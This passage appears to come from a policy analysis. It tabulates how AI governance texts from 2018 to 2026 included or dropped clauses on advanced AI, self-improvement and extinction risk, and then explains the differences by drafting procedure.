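| California, 2018 | All 23 principles endorsed | Legislators copied a complete list | No duties, so little reason to object |
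| Dubai, January 2019 | Heading on more intelligent AI | None | Drafters who knew Asilomar's wording |
| EU guidelines, 2018–2019 | Passage shortened, self-improvement cut | Disagreement among members | Doubt about superintelligence |
| OECD and G20, 2019 | Nothing included | G20 copied the OECD; none for the OECD | Focus on existing systems and common themes |
| China, June 2019 | Mild clause on future AI | None | A drafter with an interest in AGI |
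| United Kingdom, 2021 | AGI named | None | Officials who followed the debate on existential risk |
| Russia, 2021 | Clause on self-improvement and strong AI | None for the clause | Unclear |
| British and EU statements, June and September 2023 | Danger to humanity or extinction named | Experts' statement, which both cite | Better models made it credible |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Tests for self-replication | None | Companies' own testing |
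| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" kept, other wording softened | British first draft | Bargaining among governments |
| OECD revision, 2024 | Override clause added | Discussions of loss of control, including at the British summit | None needed |
| Paris and New Delhi, 2025–2026 | Warning dropped | None | Hosts with other priorities |

None of the texts that mentioned future AI before ChatGPT placed an enforceable duty on a developer, a shared feature that the usual explanations omit. People who cared about the subject could therefore add a sentence about it without giving those who did not care much reason to object.

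The European Parliament's recital demanded just as little of members, but they cut it anyway. Procedure may explain the different outcome in California. In Brussels, any member could propose an amendment to a single sentence, and members proposed five to this one. A California legislator could have tried the same, but would have been editing a published list that most of the Assembly had already agreed to sponsor.
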